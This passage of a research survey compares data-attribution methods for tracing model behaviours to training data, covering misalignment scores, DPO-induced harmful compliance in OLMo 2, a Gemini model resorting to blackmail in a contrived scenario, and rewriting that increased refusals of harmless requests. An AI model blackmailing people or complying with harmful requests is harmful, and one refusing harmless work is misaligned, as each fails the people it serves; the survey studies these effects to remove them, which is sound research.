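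| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets that were half benign and half misaligned: opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. A judge scored how "evil" the retrained models' answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four. The vector filter did well on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on mathematics, where the wrong answers don't resemble evil behaviour. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, while they report about 10% after training on a small subset chosen by influence.

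This comparison doesn't show that a direction is better than judge-weighted gradients. For ordinary influence functions, Kowal and colleagues used the judge only to pick the fine-tuned model's most evil responses, then averaged the gradients of those responses. They didn't subtract the gradients of better answers to the same questions. When one query was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned privacy and identity checks, influence functions ranked data about legal terms and tax relief highly. Centring the judge scores would cancel any subject matter that good and bad answers share.

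They also filtered a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of the difference in evil scores may come from using less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data.

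*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a fault that nobody had planted. After DPO training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers took 150 such prompts and averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals to get a direction. For each of 378,000 preference pairs, they computed the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of that difference to the direction.

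Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63% on 120 held-out prompts, a larger reduction than with a model judge or an adapted version of LESS. The judge and LESS did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 78% but made the model a little worse at mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

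Goodfire puts the cost of ranking the full dataset at about $30 for the probe, $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 prompts, which started from 8,000 candidates and took 3.2 million sampled answers. LESS used the same prompts and so needed the same search. The judge did not need it, so for a single investigation it compares better on cost than these figures imply.

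### How well a direction stands for the judge

A direction is a surrogate for the judge's score, and it can fail in ways that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. For example, a direction that detects dangerous topics rather than dangerous advice will still correlate with the judge's scores across questions, because dangerous topics draw more bad answers. But it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. A simple check is to compute the projection and the judge's score for the same completions, centre both within each question, and correlate them. A high correlation is necessary but not sufficient because, as with any surrogate, the two must also change together across retrained models.

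Goodfire tested its direction by adding it to the activations of the pre-DPO model. The model then complied with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but its responses to plain harmful requests barely changed. The direction therefore produced the specific behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. This test couldn't show whether the training pairs most aligned with the direction caused the behaviour, so the retraining test was also needed.

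A largely failed fine-tuning run can also make removing data look effective. Removing the data that one of Rosser and Lee's probes ranked highest appeared to stop the model from mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism. But the fine-tuning had largely failed, and the model behaved as it had before fine-tuning on every other measure too.

### When filtering does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee's main experiment studied ordinary behaviours that a chatbot learns during fine-tuning. They trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples from its real fine-tuning data, starting from a checkpoint that had already been trained on a good deal of instruction and reasoning text. The seven behaviours included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. A judge scored each behaviour on 100 questions.

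For each behaviour, they ranked the data with EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a model judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, no method reliably beat random removal, and some did worse. Removing 10% of the data didn't make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words like "feelings".

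Refusal was the exception, since filtering reduced it and adding the judge's or probe's top-ranked examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back. Training on coding problems alone produced the other behaviours to some degree, but not refusal.

Rosser and Lee propose two explanations. The behaviours may be spread so thinly through the data that no subset is responsible, or the model may already have learned them as part of an assistant persona, which almost any chat data can bring out. They favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours. When they started the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay, ", or counted only its usable answers, several behaviours appeared at the same rate as after fine-tuning.

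The persona explanation doesn't fit every case. By the same checks, fine-tuning seemed to teach the model to validate feelings, but filtering couldn't remove that behaviour. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, when training started from an earlier checkpoint that had seen less assistant-like text. The short training run is another limitation, because the resulting model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version.

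In support, one reader of the post suggested that the text cues a persona in many small ways that no filter would recognise. Another questioned Rosser and Lee's finding that removing bold markers from training examples did not reduce the model's use of bold. This reader's quick replication found that removing them from the right data did reduce it. The replication also found far more bold text in the untuned model's answers than the post reported, which would leave less for fine-tuning to explain. The reader warned that differences in the test questions might be responsible.

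Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports a more controlled test. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example responses.) The team fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts, with responses either from a stronger Gemini model or from OLMo's original training data. After training on the Gemini responses, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and often resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. It did both much less after training on the OLMo data.

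The team then started from the Gemini responses and changed only the data for the 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date. Replacing those responses with OLMo's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern when the team replaced the responses to the 540 role-play prompts or deleted those prompts. The deleted examples were clearly relevant to the behaviour, but the rest of the Gemini data could produce it without them.

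This is the same redundancy as in the earlier example of ten documents that state one fact. Google DeepMind therefore argues that attribution based on removing a little data works well for behaviours that depend on a few examples, but poorly for persona-like behaviours, which any large enough part of the data can cause. The top-ranked data may still be relevant even when removing it changes nothing.

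### Rewriting the influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, made the same comparison for examples chosen by influence. They wanted language models to abstain from questions with no reliable answer. For each of four models, they used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on the log-likelihood of 300 suitable abstentions. They took the 1,600 examples at either end of the ranking and deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses. They used a model judge to assess whether the retrained models abstained.

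Deleting or reweighting examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the weight or the number of examples didn't help. Replacing the responses with abstentions worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest influence rewritten | Lowest influence rewritten |
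|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

A first-order estimate suggests why. Deleting an example changes the measurement by $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$. Replacing it with a rewritten version $\tilde z$ changes the measurement by

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(\tilde z)-\mathcal{I}(z)}{n}.$$

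If the original response has an influence of −1 and an abstention would have an influence of +6, deleting the example gains 1 unit and rewriting it as an abstention gains 7. Luo and colleagues found a similar shift when they recomputed influence for the rewritten examples, as those with negative influence became positive. They caution that rewriting is too large a change for the original scores to predict its effect.

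The success of rewriting therefore only partly supports the influence scores. Rewriting helped at both ends of the ranking, and for OLMo2-1B, ranking by the size of the influence, regardless of sign, also worked well. EK-FAC evidently found prompts where a new response would matter, but it didn't reliably predict what the original responses contributed. None of the nine selection methods that Luo and colleagues compared used a judge to pick out unanswerable prompts, so a simpler method might have done as well.

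The models also abstained more often when they shouldn't have. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the lowest-influence examples left overall accuracy at 70%, because new unnecessary abstentions cancelled out the correct ones. In a similar experiment on refusing harmful requests, rewriting the highest-influence examples raised the model's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered its score on XSTest, which penalises refusing harmless requests, from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting random examples left both scores almost unchanged.

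### Designing the retraining test

A good retraining test removes equal amounts of data from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, and at random. Removing only the top can mislead, because the behaviour will also weaken if those examples are important for training in general. If the ranking is specific to the behaviour, removing the bottom should leave the behaviour stronger than random removal does.

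Using both ends also reduces the number of runs needed. If the misalignment rate varies by 4 percentage points between runs of the same condition, detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions at three standard errors takes 12 runs of each. In Paulo and colleagues' career data, the two ends differed by almost 15 points, and detecting that difference at the same noise level would take two runs of each. The comparison with random removal still needs the larger number, and each random run should remove a different set.

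The test should compare the attribution ranking with a ranking by a judge that reads only the training examples and has the behaviour described in its instructions. A general harmfulness classifier is too weak a baseline when the behaviour is something other than harmfulness or when every example is harmful. The test has six conditions: no removal, random removal, and removal of the top or bottom examples in each ranking. At 12 runs per condition, this takes 72 runs, which is practical for a small adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a full training run.

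It is best to set aside whole types of question for testing before computing any gradients, because new wordings of the same questions are too easy a test. A second judge from another model family should score the final answers. The evaluation should also cover the narrow task, general competence and unnecessary refusals in the same runs. If removing examples from either end of the ranking has the same effect as removing random ones, the next step is to replace the responses in the top-ranked examples and in an equal number of random ones. A larger effect for the top-ranked set would mean the ranking had identified relevant prompts, even though deleting them had no more effect than random removal.
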